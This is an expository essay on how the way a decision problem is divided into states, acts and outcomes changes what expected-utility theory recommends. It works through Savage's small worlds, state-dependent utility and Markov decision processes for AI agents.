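# How the choice of states, acts and outcomes shapes what decision theory recommends and what models of AI agents predict

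## What are states, acts and outcomes?

Decision theory studies how agents choose, and how they ought to choose, when they cannot be sure what each choice will lead to. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which software agents learn by trial and error to collect reward, uses closely related mathematics. In both fields, before anyone can calculate which act is best, someone has to divide the situation into states (the things the agent does not control), acts (the things it can do) and outcomes (the results it cares about).

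Two people can describe the same situation differently and both get the facts right. Often the difference is harmless, but sometimes the same decision rule recommends different acts under the two descriptions. Predictions about how an AI agent would behave can also change with the description.

### The omelette table

The standard example comes from *Foundations of Statistics* (1972; first edition 1954), by the statistician Leonard Savage. A cook takes over an omelette after someone has broken five good eggs into a bowl. A sixth egg lies beside the bowl, and the cook must either use it or waste it. Savage considers three acts and two states of the egg, which give six outcomes.

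| Act | Egg is good | Egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelette | no omelette, five good eggs destroyed |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash | five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelette, one good egg destroyed | five-egg omelette |

The columns are states. A state is a way things might be that settles what each act would lead to. Exactly one state obtains, and the cook cannot control which one. Savage's definition is demanding, since it requires a state to be a description of the world "leaving no relevant aspect undescribed". An event is a set of states. For example, "at least one egg in the carton is rotten" is an event that is true in many different states of the carton.

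The cells are outcomes, which Savage calls "consequences". An outcome is what results from an act in a state, and Savage lets it include anything the person might care about, such as money, health or the approval of friends.

The rows are acts. Savage defines an act as a function from states to outcomes, which is a rule that pairs each state with one outcome. Most people would instead call breaking an egg a movement of the hands. In Savage's sense, "break it into the bowl" is the rule that pairs "good" with a six-egg omelette and "rotten" with no omelette and five wasted eggs. He reasons that if two acts had the same outcome in every state, nobody would have any grounds for choosing between them, so the theory may as well count them as one. Changing the states in the columns or the outcomes in the cells therefore changes the acts too.

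To get a recommendation out of the table, the cook needs a probability for each state and a utility for each outcome, a number that measures how good the outcome is. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(act) = P(state 1) × u(outcome in state 1) + P(state 2) × u(outcome in state 2) + …

Briggs (2014), in *Decision Theory, Lecture 1*, works this through for a kitchen with only two acts, using the same bowl or a new one. The egg is good with probability 0.8. Six eggs and one dish to wash have a utility of 5, six eggs and two dishes 4, five eggs and two dishes 3, and no eggs with one dirty dish −1. The sums are:

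Same bowl: 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−1) = 3.8

New bowl: 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 3 = 3.8

The rule is to prefer the act with the higher expected utility, so this cook should be indifferent.

Briggs stipulates these numbers, but Savage wanted to derive them from a person's preferences among acts alone, using a representation theorem. If those preferences obey certain axioms, such as transitivity (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), the theorem shows that there are probabilities for the states and utilities for the outcomes such that the person always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), the probabilities in Savage's version are unique, and the utilities are unique apart from the choice of a zero and a unit.

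Gaifman and Liu (2017), in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, point out that a real cook starts from how likely the egg is to be good and how annoying a dirty saucer would be, and forms a preference from those, rather than the other way round. They also observe that two states are too few for the theorem, because preferences over such a small table limit the probabilities but don't determine them. Savage therefore needs a far richer set of states, together with preferences over acts that no cook could perform, such as one that produces a good six-egg omelette even though the sixth egg is rotten. So the description of the problem affects what anyone could infer about the cook's beliefs, as well as what the cook should do.

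### Redrawing the table

Savage acknowledged that the cook's situation did not determine his table. He called his list of three acts "not too great an oversimplification", and a page later he expanded the table to cover a cook who does not know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelette. This doubles the number of states from two to four, since the egg may be good or rotten, and one rotten egg may or may not spoil the whole omelette.

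Both sets of states are partitions, which means they divide the possibilities into cells that do not overlap and leave nothing out. Savage's four-state version refines the two-state version because each of its cells fits inside one of the original two. Merging the four states back into two is called coarsening. Sometimes neither of two partitions refines the other. For example, one person might sort eggs into good and rotten, and another into brown and white.

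The number of states grows quickly as the description becomes more detailed. If the cook cares about every egg in a carton of twelve, and each may be good or rotten, there are 2¹² = 4,096 states. If only the brown egg matters, "the only brown egg is rotten" is a complete state. In the description of the whole carton, the same statement covers 2,048 states. This coarsening merges states without ruling out any possibility. A cook who decides that rotten eggs are too rare to consider simplifies differently, by deleting a state.

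Acts and outcomes can also be divided more finely. If the omelette fails, the cook might have toast or take the family to a restaurant. Savage would then replace "break it into the bowl" with several acts, each with a plan for that failure. Briggs divides the outcomes further by asking whether the cook will wash the extra dish or leave it for a roommate, and how the roommate would react.

Such additions can do more than make the picture more detailed. Briggs also gives a larger version of the kitchen example, in which the cook can order pizza if the omelette fails and the pizzeria may be open or closed. The table below shows the utilities. Briggs lists using the new bowl twice, with and without the pizza order, but both entries have the same outcomes, so they are one act by Savage's definition.

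| Act | Good, open (0.6) | Rotten, open (0.15) | Good, closed (0.2) | Rotten, closed (0.05) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same bowl, order pizza if it fails | 5 | 2 | 5 | −2 | 4.2 |
| Same bowl, no order | 5 | −2 | 5 | −2 | 3.6 |
| New bowl | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3.8 |

The larger table breaks the tie, and the cook should now use the same bowl and plan to order pizza if the egg is rotten. The probability of a rotten egg is still 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.2, and every outcome with eggs in it has kept its utility. The recommendation changes because the larger table splits the old cell "no eggs, one dish", with its utility of −1, into pizza, with a utility of 2, and going hungry, with a utility of −2. Given a rotten egg, the pizzeria is open three times in four, so a cook who plans to order has an expected utility of 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × (−2) = 1.

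The smaller table would also give 4.2 if the cook had entered 1 instead of −1 in one cell, so its defender can fairly say that the mistake was that entry, not the use of only two states. But to enter the right number, the cook would have had to know what the larger table contains. Savage called such simplified descriptions "small worlds", and whether anyone can trust them depends largely on this difficulty.

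### Propositions, trees and Markov decision processes

Savage's table is one format among several, and the words "state", "act" and "outcome" do not keep quite the same meaning in the others.

In 1965 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey published a rival to Savage's theory that treats states, acts and outcomes all as propositions. Propositions are true or false, and philosophers commonly treat them as sets of possible worlds. An act is a proposition the agent can make true, such as "I break the egg into the bowl". A state is a proposition such as "the egg is rotten". As Thoma explains in *Decision Theory*, an outcome can simply be an act and a state joined together, as in "I break the egg into the bowl and it is rotten". A coarse description joins finer ones with "or". For example, the coarse outcome "the cook has pizza or goes hungry" joins the finer outcomes "the cook has pizza" and "the cook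 goes hungry".

Jeffrey replaces expected utility with a quantity he calls desirability. To find the desirability of a proposition p, divide p into the different ways p₁, p₂, … in which it could be true, and take the average:

Des(p) = Des(p₁) × P(p₁ | p) + Des(p₂) × P(p₂ | p) + …

Here P(p₁ | p) is the probability of p₁ given p. The formula therefore allows for acts that change how likely the states are, which Savage's does not. Breaking an egg into a bowl doesn't change the probability that the egg was fresh, so with Briggs's first set of numbers the answer is again 3.8. We can divide p as coarsely or as finely as we like. The encyclopedia's example is "it is raining", which we could divide by whether we go to the beach or by the exact rainfall in millimetres per hour.

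A decision tree shows the order of events, which a table leaves out. In the pizza problem, the tree begins at a choice point with two branches, same bowl and new bowl. The same-bowl branch leads to a chance point, where the egg turns out to be good or rotten. If it is rotten, there is a second choice, whether to order pizza, and ordering leads to a second chance point, for the pizzeria. Acts are the branches that leave choice points. Each chance point reveals part of the state, and the outcomes are at the tips of the tree.

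One can convert a tree into a table by listing complete plans, such as "same bowl, and order pizza if it fails". Savage approved of this and regarded the choice of a whole plan as a single decision. But the table can hide whether the agent would carry out each plan. In the encyclopedia's example, Ulysses must sail past the sirens. He can have himself tied to the mast, or sail unrestrained and decide later whether to continue home. In a table of his plans, the best is to sail unrestrained, hear the song and carry on to Ithaca. On the tree, that plan includes a second choice, where Ulysses predicts that he will stay on the island for good, so having himself tied up looks wiser. Decision theorists still dispute whether the table should include plans that the agent does not expect to carry out.

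The Markov decision process, or MDP, is the format that matters most for AI. Ding's Princeton dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), defines it by the usual five components: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor. At each time step, the agent takes an action in its current state, receives a reward, and moves to the next state.

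Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto give a small example in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their 2018 textbook. A robot collects empty cans in an office. It has two states, battery high and battery low. It can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also go and recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery runs flat, someone has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3. A reward function is a rule that assigns such numbers to each state, or to each state and action (Ding's version also takes in the state that follows). A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in every situation it may meet, for instance "search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low". The policy's score is the expected value of the sum

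R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Savage's state is fixed from the start and the cook can't change it, whereas the robot's state changes from step to step, partly because of what the robot does. The nearest equivalent of a Savage state would be a full specification of how every chance event would turn out under every course of action, which nobody writes down. The equivalent of a Savage act is the whole policy, because both provide for every contingency. The equivalent of an outcome is the entire sequence of states and actions, and its utility is the discounted total of its rewards. The choice of states therefore also limits what goals the agent can have. A reward function defined on two battery levels and three actions cannot favour cans from one particular office,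 because the states and actions don't distinguish between offices.

Under the Markov condition, the next state depends only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto describe this as "a restriction not on the decision process, but on the state", so the modeler must include in the state everything about the past that still affects what happens next. For example, if a battery that has just dropped to "low" will last another hour but one that dropped to "low" yesterday will not, two battery levels are not enough. Ding distinguishes policies that depend only on the current state from those that depend on the whole history of states, actions and rewards. When the transition probabilities and the reward function satisfy the Markov condition and do not change over time, some policy of the first kind is optimal. If the agent cannot observe the full state, the survey *Reinforcement Learning*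 (2024) has it keep an internal state that it updates with each observation, and the designer must also choose the form of that internal state.

Sutton and Barto call such choices "more art than science", and the modeller has a great deal of freedom in making them. An action in an MDP may be a voltage applied to a robot's motor or a decision to go to graduate school. Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory*, accepts that some descriptions are more useful than others, but argues that because many are permissible, the solution to a decision problem should not depend on which one the agent uses. Many changes of description meet this standard. Splitting each state of the kitchen by whether there is a dust storm on Mars leaves every expected utility unchanged, since the outcomes in the two halves are the same. But if the states are split by whether the pizzeria is open, and the cook is allowed to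 telephone, a tie becomes a clear preference. Any result in decision theory, and any theorem about what AI agents will tend to do, therefore raises the question of whether it would hold under a different description or is a product of the one chosen.

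## What did Savage mean by a small world, and when can its answer be trusted?

Savage did not expect anyone to write down a decision table that left nothing out. He described the problem as a conflict between two proverbs, "Look before you leap" and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". His theory follows the first, since it treats the choice of a whole plan as one decision. Taken to its limit, that proverb would require a person to consider every possible policy for the rest of their life, in every detail and for every state of the world, and to choose one now. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" because no human being has the capacity to do it. He thought people could not even plan a picnic or play a game of chess this way.

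Instead, people cross bridges when they come to them. In Savage's account, this means restricting attention to a world small enough that they can look before they leap, as the cook does with one egg and three acts. Savage could not state criteria for choosing a small world. He suspected that the choice depends on judgment and experience, but added that everyone makes such choices often and that people largely agree in practice. He did try, in section 5.5 of his book, to say what would make a small world satisfactory.

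### Building a small world

Savage's example is Jones, who can buy a sedan for $1,000, buy a convertible for $1,000, or keep his money. The simplest analysis treats these as three certain outcomes. But a convertible is fragile, and Jones will think it worth having only if he gets the long holiday he hopes for in warm, scenic country. If he or someone in his family falls ill, he will need the cash. If inflation is high, he will be glad to have bought something durable. Owning the convertible is therefore an uncertain prospect that Jones treats as a final result. Savage doubted that anyone could ever come close to describing a truly final result.

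To study such simplifications, Savage compared them with an imaginary grand world, which he discussed "tongue in cheek". A grand-world state specifies everything that bears on Jones's life, including his health, his holidays and the price level. A grand-world outcome is whatever Jones would finally experience. Jones assigns a probability P to each grand-world event and a utility to each outcome, and ranks grand-world acts by expected utility.

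Savage then partitions the grand-world states, and each cell of the partition becomes one small-world state. He uses a few grand-world acts as the small-world outcomes. "Owning the convertible" pairs each grand-world state with an experience, perhaps a drive along the coast in one state and a hurried sale to pay a hospital bill in another. By Savage's definition, it is therefore a grand-world act, even though Jones's small table lists it as an outcome.

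A small-world act pairs each small-world state with a small-world outcome. Savage's example is a lottery in which Jones may win a sedan, a convertible, $1,000 or nothing. The small-world state determines which prize goes with which ticket, and Jones chooses a ticket. Each prize leaves some uncertainty about what will follow, even "nothing", since life without a new car has its own uncertainties. Strictly, a cash prize is an opportunity to choose among many purchases, and Savage represents the prize by the best of those acts.

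Every small-world act corresponds to exactly one grand-world act. To find what a ticket would bring in a grand-world state, we look up which cell contains that state, which prize the ticket gives in that cell, and what the prize would amount to in that state. Savage stipulates that Jones ranks the tickets exactly as he ranks the corresponding grand-world acts, so Jones's small-world preferences are correct by definition. It remains uncertain whether the small world also represents his beliefs correctly, and whether he could have worked out the ranking without consulting the grand world.

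Savage calls a small world a pseudo-microcosm if preferences within it satisfy all seven of his postulates, so that his theorem supplies a probability for its events and a utility for its outcomes. He calls it a microcosm if those probabilities and utilities also match the grand world's. Although the probabilities may not match, he found to his surprise that the utilities always do. In any pseudo-microcosm, an outcome's expected utility as a grand-world act will serve as its small-world utility.

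### Which probability do small-world choices reveal?

Take an event B and two small-world outcomes, f and g. On average, f is better than g by d₁ if B holds and by d₂ if it does not. These averages are conditional expected utilities, calculated in the grand world.

Getting f for certain instead of g raises Jones's expected utility by P(B)d₁ + P(not-B)d₂. Getting f only if B holds, and g otherwise, raises it by P(B)d₁ alone. Suppose an observer sees only the small world and assumes that f and g each have one fixed utility. For this observer, the gain from "f if B" must equal the gain from "f for certain" multiplied by the probability of B. The observer therefore divides one by the other and gets

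Q(B) = P(B)d₁ / [P(B)d₁ + P(not-B)d₂]

Q is the probability that the small world reveals. If d₁ = d₂, they cancel and Q(B) = P(B). If they differ, and B is neither certain nor impossible, Q(B) is wrong. The revealed odds on B are the true odds multiplied by d₁/d₂.

Inflation gives Jones a problem of this kind. Let B be the event that prices stay stable, and suppose Jones gives it a probability of 0.5. If B occurs, a car is better for him than $1,000 by 1 unit of utility. If inflation is high, the car is better by 3 units, because inflation erodes the value of the money but not of the car. The table shows how much better each ticket is than having $1,000.

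| Ticket | Stable prices (0.5) | High inflation (0.5) | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 in either case | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Car if prices are stable, otherwise $1,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Car if inflation is high, otherwise $1,000 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Car in either case | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The formula gives 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3) = 0.25. Jones thinks prices have a 50% chance of being stable, but he bets as if the chance were 25%, so his bets would mislead anyone who used them to forecast inflation. For example, he would be indifferent between the "car if prices are stable" ticket and a raffle ticket with a 25% chance of winning the car, since 0.25 × 2 = 0.5.

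Jones can also be misled himself. Suppose he must choose between the "car if prices are stable" ticket and a raffle ticket with a 40% chance of the car. In his small table, he gives the car a utility of 2 and the money a utility of 0, both correct as averages, and uses his actual probability of 0.5 for stable prices. By this table, the first ticket is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1 and the raffle ticket is worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so he would choose the first. But in the grand world the first ticket is worth only 0.5, so he should take the raffle ticket.

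He could correct the table by changing the probability from 0.5 to 0.25, though he does not believe the new figure. Or he could keep 0.5 and give the car a utility of 1 in the first column and 3 in the second. Either way, like the cook with the pizzeria, he would first have to think about what the small table leaves out.

In Savage's own counterexample, every grand-world state is a point (x, y) in a square with sides of length 1, and the probability of an event is its area. The small-world states are the vertical lines, so the small world records x and ignores y. The outcomes are zero and some multiples of a single prize, whose utility may vary from point to point. If the prize is worth 2x, for example, its average value is 0.5 in the left half of the square and 1.5 in the right half. The ratio is again one to three, so the revealed probability of the left half is again 0.25, even though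 its area is 0.5. This small world satisfies all seven of Savage's postulates, so a person could check their preferences against them and find nothing wrong.

### Why all pairs of outcomes must agree

If Jones's small world contains several pairs of outcomes, his preferences fit a single probability only if d₁/d₂ is the same for every pair.

Suppose Jones can also bet for a prize of $5,000, which is better than $1,000 by 8 if prices stay stable and by 4 if inflation halves what money can buy. Bets for this prize imply a probability of stable prices of 0.5 × 8 / (0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 4), or about 0.67, whereas bets for the car implied 0.25. Jones would rather bet on inflation when the prize is a car and on stable prices when it is $5,000, so no single probability can represent both preferences.

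Savage's fourth postulate, P4, rules out such cases. It requires that if a person prefers betting on one event to betting on another, they prefer it whatever the prize. In a small world with only two outcomes, P4 holds automatically because there is only one prize to bet for. With three or more outcomes, the postulates can all hold only if every difference in value between outcomes changes by the same factor from one state to another. They can still all hold when that factor is three, as with Jones's car.

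His third postulate, P3, excludes a more drastic case by requiring that someone who prefers one constant act to another still prefers it after learning that some event has occurred. A constant act has the same outcome in every state, and Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, suggest thinking of it as a gift rather than a bet. Savage considers a person who can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket before a picnic, without knowing whether the picnic will be near water. If the outcomes are owning the suit and owning the racket, the preference reverses with the location, which violates P3. Suppose the suit is better by 3 near water and worse by 1 elsewhere, and the two locations are equally likely. The formula would give the picnic near water a probability of 1.5 / (1.5 − 0.5) = 1.5, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1.

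Savage concluded that this description is wrong. Buying the suit and buying the racket are acts, and the outcomes are experiences such as swimming with friends, or sitting on the beach with a new racket while they swim. He thought no event could reverse a preference between outcomes described this fully. He was also encouraged that one can usually enlarge a small world into a pseudo-microcosm without too much difficulty. But enlarging it until the postulates hold removes only the failures that show up as violations of the postulates.

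For a pseudo-microcosm to be a microcosm, d₁ must equal d₂ for every event. Checking one pair of outcomes of unequal value is enough, because in a pseudo-microcosm every other such pair has the same ratio. The pair would meet this condition if each outcome had a grand-world utility that stayed the same in every state. Savage took "some consolation" from this, but he conceded that the idea of such an outcome already takes the grand world "pretty seriously".

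### State-dependent utility

Economists and philosophers call this difficulty the problem of state-dependent utility, where an outcome's value depends on the state in which the agent receives it. Baccelli (2019) explains in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* that the problem threatens the whole project of inferring beliefs from choices.

The algebra is short. Suppose that probabilities p and a fixed utility function u represent someone's choices. Pick any other probabilities q, as long as neither p nor q gives any state a probability of zero. In each state s, replace the utility u by u multiplied by p(s)/q(s). Then

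p(s) × u = q(s) × [p(s)/q(s)] × u

Every act has the same expected utility as before, so the new pair predicts the same choices. Savage's theorem gives a unique probability only if we assume that utility does not depend on the state. Baccelli quotes the economist Edi Karni, who calls this assumption a "convention" that the axioms do not imply.

One of Baccelli's examples, taken from earlier work by Schervish and colleagues, involves two currencies. A bettor is indifferent between winning 10 dollars if an event E occurs and winning 10 dollars if it does not. If a dollar is worth the same to them in both cases, they give E a probability of 1/2. One unit of a second currency buys one dollar if E occurs and two dollars if it does not, so the bettor is also indifferent between winning 10 units if E occurs and 5 units if it does not. An economist who assumes that the second currency has the fixed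 value will infer that E has a probability of 1/3. The bettor's choices fit both assumptions, so they cannot show which currency to use.

Jones's case has the same structure, because two accounts fit his choices between cars and cash. One combines his true beliefs with a car whose advantage over cash is 1 or 3, depending on the state. The other combines a probability of 0.25 with a car of fixed value. In the grand world the first is correct, because we stipulated his beliefs, but an observer who has only the choices can't tell which is correct.

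The economist Robert Aumann raised the problem with Savage in 1971. *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987), which Jacques Drèze printed as an appendix to one of his essays, describes a man whose beloved wife needs a dangerous operation. The man thinks she has an even chance of surviving. He may still prefer a bet that pays $100 if she survives to one that pays $100 if a coin lands heads, because money would mean little to him without her. If $100 adds 3 units of utility to his life with her and 1 to his life without her, his bets will imply that he puts her chance of survival at 0.75, though he actually puts it at 0.5.

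Savage replied later that month that the difficulty was serious, that he had known about it for some time, and that he would live with it until something better came along. He also defended using combinations of states and outcomes that could never occur, writing that he could contemplate the wife dying medically and still being restored to her husband in good health. If the husband can value "$100 and my wife is well" even in the state where she dies, that outcome has the same value in both states, and bets with such prizes would reveal his belief correctly.

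This requires the husband to have preferences about impossible acts. Gaifman and Liu object to what they call the constant act assumption, which says that for every outcome, there is an act that produces it in every state. In their example, a traveller can reach a nearby city by plane or by train, and Savage's proof requires the traveller to evaluate "arrived by plane at such a time" in the state where the airline has cancelled the flight. They prove that for acts with finitely many possible outcomes, two constant acts of unequal value are enough to derive the utilities. Savage likewise needed only two constant outcomes to confirm that a pseudo-microcosm was a microcosm. Gaifman and Liu's result reduces the number of impossible acts that an agent must evaluate, but it doesn't solve the problem of state-dependence, because we still have to assume that the two outcomes have the same value in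 every state.

Other theorists have looked for additional evidence to separate belief from value. Karni and Schmeidler's *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences* uses changes in an agent's preferences after new information about which states are likely. Drèze relied on cases in which the agent can influence which state occurs. If the husband can pay for a better surgeon, the amount he is willing to pay depends on how much better his life is when she survives, which bets on her survival wouldn't reveal. According to Baccelli, many economists concluded that beliefs can be identified only when the agent has such influence. He argues that this influence is sufficient but not necessary, and that some rivals of expected utility theory are less exposed to the problem, though he finds it no less embarrassing for the method. In a separate article on the betting approach to beliefs,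 Baccelli argues that any complete solution needs preferences that extend beyond choices, which is a large concession because the theory's appeal was that it needed only choices.

### When is a small world safe?

Savage was confident that d₁ = d₂ in one kind of case. When someone draws numbered tickets from a drum, the numbers affect an ordinary person's life only through the prizes. A car is worth as much to Jones if ticket 17 comes up as if ticket 18 does. More exactly, the draw is statistically independent of the grand-world acts that serve as prizes, and this independence implies that d₁ = d₂.

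Savage thought the chance of being taken in by a pseudo-microcosm was "remote", but regarded the lack of a usable test as "ground for caution". His optimism seems justified for lotteries and coin tosses. It is harder to share for the price level, an operation or an election, because people care about these events even when they have no bet on them, and the events often change what money and goods are worth to them. A theory of personal probability is also most needed for these events, because nobody can calculate their chances from a physical mechanism, as they can for a lottery.

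In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) argues more generally that people construct their small worlds, probabilities and preferences rather than finding them ready-made. On his view, an expected-utility analysis is an argument by analogy: it compares a real decision to a gambler's in a pure game of chance. The analogy may or may not be convincing, and sometimes a different argument is better. Savage's condition helps to explain where the analogy breaks down. The draw in a game of chance does not affect the value of the prizes, but Jones's table fails because inflation affects the value of the prizes in it.

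Shafer also argues that Savage's case for the postulates relies on assumptions about people that experiments have refuted. Savage could reply to part of this, because he compared the postulates to logic. People make logical mistakes but want to correct them when someone points them out, and he said he felt the same discomfort when he found that his own preferences were circular. That reply works for a person who already has a table and has ranked its acts inconsistently. It doesn't help someone decide which table to draw, and Savage admitted that he had no general principles for that choice.

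Some economists go further and hold that Savage himself confined his theory to small worlds. They quote his statement that the "Look before you leap" principle is "preposterous if carried to extremes", and take a small world to be one in which a person can think through every piece of information they might ever receive. Such a person would ask what probabilities they would hold after each possible course of events, adjust the answers until they were consistent, and then derive their present probabilities from them. In a large world, where something may happen that a person never thought of, that person could not finish this process, and on this reading would not be required to follow Savage's postulates.

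Savage applied the word "preposterous" to the proverb taken to its limit, not to his postulates, and in the same sentence he called the principle the proper subject of his book. The economists are right that he relied on small worlds to make the theory usable by people, but they have changed the meaning of the term. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Rational Learning* (2017) similarly defines a small world as a situation whose structure is fully known. Chess would then count as small, since its rules are fully known, yet Savage used it as an example of a problem too large for anyone to plan completely. The small world of section 5.5 can also mislead a person who is never surprised. Jones knew all along that there might be inflation, but he mistakenly treated the car and the money as if inflation did not affect their value.

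Loui (1989), in *Defeasible Decisions*, objects that Savage retreated to an ideal in which a small table already implicitly accounts for whatever it leaves out, so making those things explicit can never change the choice. This fairly describes how Savage defined small-world preferences, but the ideal doesn't hold when people estimate the table's entries directly. In Loui's example, someone is deciding whether to rent an Alfa Romeo or an economy car, which has a utility of 2. There is a 0.4 chance that the renter's department will pay for the Alfa. Considering the expense and the pleasure of driving it, the renter values the Alfa at 10 if the department pays and −1 if it does not, so its expected utility is 3.4. The renter then considers how the head of department would react and lowers the values to 8 and −4. The Alfa's expected utility falls to 0.8, which makes the economy car the better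 choice.

Loui treats each table as an argument that a more complete table can defeat. The renter starts with a small table, enlarges it while there is time, and acts on the best argument found so far. The renter doesn't have to describe everything in advance, which would be impossible, but one more consideration might have changed the choice back to the Alfa.

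## Would one complete description solve the problem?

One possible remedy for the renter's trouble is to count only the final table, which already contains every consideration. Savage introduced his grand world half in jest, but the philosopher James Joyce takes it seriously. In *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), he holds that a choice in a small world is rational only if it matches what the agent would choose in the grand world.

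The grand world can serve as a standard even if nobody writes it down. A shopper who rounds every price to the nearest dollar never calculates the exact bill, yet the exact bill still determines whether the rounding did any harm. Similarly, a cook who ignores the pizzeria relies on it making no difference, but in Briggs's kitchen it did. Joyce's standard explains why we regard the larger table there as correcting the smaller one. Joyce also wanted a theory that people could use on small tables. Stern (2017) reports in *Interventionist decision theory* that Joyce criticised David Lewis's version of causal decision theory for failing to apply to the small-world decisions people face.

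Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, set out two reasons for preferring the finest description. The first is that value belongs to fine-grained outcomes. Jones, for example, ultimately cares about how his life goes, and owning a convertible matters only as part of that. The second is that a description should include any detail that might change the decision.

For expected utility, the choice of description is harmless if each coarse outcome has a utility equal to the average of the finer ones inside it. Other decision rules lack this property. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory lets a cautious agent give less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome, for instance by squaring that chance. If a gamble offers equal chances of 0, 1 and 2 units of utility, this agent starts from 0, adds (2/3)² for the chance of getting at least 1, and adds (1/3)² for the chance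 of getting 2, for a total of 5/9. Merging the two worst outcomes into one, with the value of 1/4 that the same rule assigns to them, lowers the gamble's value to 4/9.

Buchak therefore restricts her theory to final outcomes, but Thoma and Weisberg show that this can reverse a preference the theory was meant to accommodate. Many people prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Buchak's rule yields this preference when the decision table lists only the prizes as outcomes. But illness or a lawsuit could still ruin a millionaire's life, so in the grand world the million is a gamble too. When Thoma and Weisberg replaced each prize with a bell curve of possible lives, the rule gave the gamble a value of 0.900 and the "sure" million a value of 0.887.

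The philosopher Edward McClennen replied that agents decide for themselves where to stop, and that value lies at whatever level they choose. His reply may suit someone who has no wish to look further, but not Loui's renter, who cared about the head of department's reaction all along and hadn't thought of it yet.

### Preferences about things too large to grasp

Kim (2012), in *The Context-Sensitivity of Rationality and Knowledge*, raises the more basic objection that no human being can have an opinion about how likely a complete state is, because it would describe the whole history of the world, past and future. Kim compares asking for such an opinion to asking someone which of two sounds is more pleasant when both are too high to hear. The person might give an answer, but it would express no judgment, so there would be no judgments that could be required to be consistent. Extra memory would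 not help, because a person could store the description and still have no view about how likely it is. Kim also doubts that a final description exists, since it may always be possible to enrich the language it is written in.

A defender of the grand world can reply that most details are irrelevant. Kim makes this precise by calling a model sufficiently detailed if the agent's preferences would stay the same under every further refinement. A stronger version requires the agent's probabilities and utilities to stay the same too, much like Savage's condition for a microcosm. Someone with such a model would know some of their grand-world preferences without having to understand the grand world.

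In Kim's example, Carl can spend a small inheritance on snorkelling in the Maldives, or invest it in the hope of affording a trip to Mount Everest. Dividing the states by whether the stock market rises may not affect his choice, but if he had been picturing himself at the summit, dividing them by whether the weather lets him reach it may change his mind. Carl can't know that his model is detailed enough unless he knows the effect of distinctions he hasn't yet considered. Kim rejects the comprehensive view and argues that people construct beliefs and desires for each decision, relative to the goal they have adopted for it.

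This is a strong objection to treating the grand world as a set of attitudes that people already have. It has less force against Joyce's standard, because that standard concerns what the agent *would* choose. But if people construct their preferences as they deliberate, as Shafer also argued, there may be no fact about what Carl would prefer among alternatives he could never understand.

### Acts that nobody could perform

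Savage's theorem creates a separate difficulty because it requires preferences over every function from states to outcomes. The omelette table has two states and six outcomes, so there are 6² = 36 functions, and the cook can perform three of them. Six of the 36 are constant acts, which give the same outcome in both states. One of these gives "five-egg omelette, one good egg destroyed" even when the sixth egg is rotten and there is no good egg to destroy.

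In a small table, we can avoid the contradiction by describing outcomes more vaguely. An outcome described only as a "five-egg omelette" is possible whether the sixth egg is good or rotten. The grand world needs more detailed outcomes. Savage solved the problem of the bathing suit and the tennis racket by describing outcomes so fully that no event could change their value. For the husband in Aumann's example, a full description of an outcome must include whether his wife survives, and that also tells us which state has occurred. Once every outcome fixes its state, no act can have the same outcome in two states. So the closer a description comes to the grand world, the fewer of the acts in Savage's theorem remain possible.

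Gaifman and Liu accept decision theory's assumption that people have unlimited powers of logic and calculation, but they object to also requiring the cook to compare washing a saucer with a miracle in which a rotten egg makes a good omelet.

Their alternative needs only two constant acts. It assigns utilities only to feasible outcomes, meaning those that some act produces in an event the agent does not rule out. Suppose winning $100 and winning nothing are possible in every state, with utilities 1 and 0. The traveller can then value "arrived by plane" by considering only the states where the plane flies and looking for a bet on the $100 that would be exactly as good in those states. If that bet has a 60% chance of paying, arriving by plane has a utility of 0.6.

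Gaifman and Liu also reduce the number of states. Savage's proof requires at least as many states as there are points on a line, while theirs can use a countable collection of events, built as the limit of a growing sequence of finite models. This is closer to how people extend a description, one distinction at a time. But their proof still doesn't cover the grand world in its purest form, where every outcome fixes its state. It needs at least two constant acts, so at least two outcomes must be coarse enough to occur in every state.

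### Building states out of acts and outcomes

Some economists reverse Savage's order. They start with the actions someone could take and the outcomes that could follow, and define a state as a function from actions to outcomes, so that each state specifies which outcome each action would lead to.

*A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty* (Schipper, 2016) gives an example with two actions, owning a firm or not owning it, and two outcomes, $100 or nothing. A state assigns one of these outcomes to each action, so there are 2² = 4 states.

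| Action | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own the firm | $100 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Don't own it | $100 | $0 | $100 | $0 |

An act in Savage's sense pairs each of these states with an outcome, which gives 2⁴ = 16 acts. Most of them contradict the states they are defined on. Every action pays $100 in s₁ and nothing in s₄, so an act that assigns a different outcome to either state is incoherent. Only s₂ and s₃ leave a choice of outcome, so four acts are coherent. Two are the original actions, and the other two are contracts, such as one that makes the agent the owner in s₂ but not in s₃.

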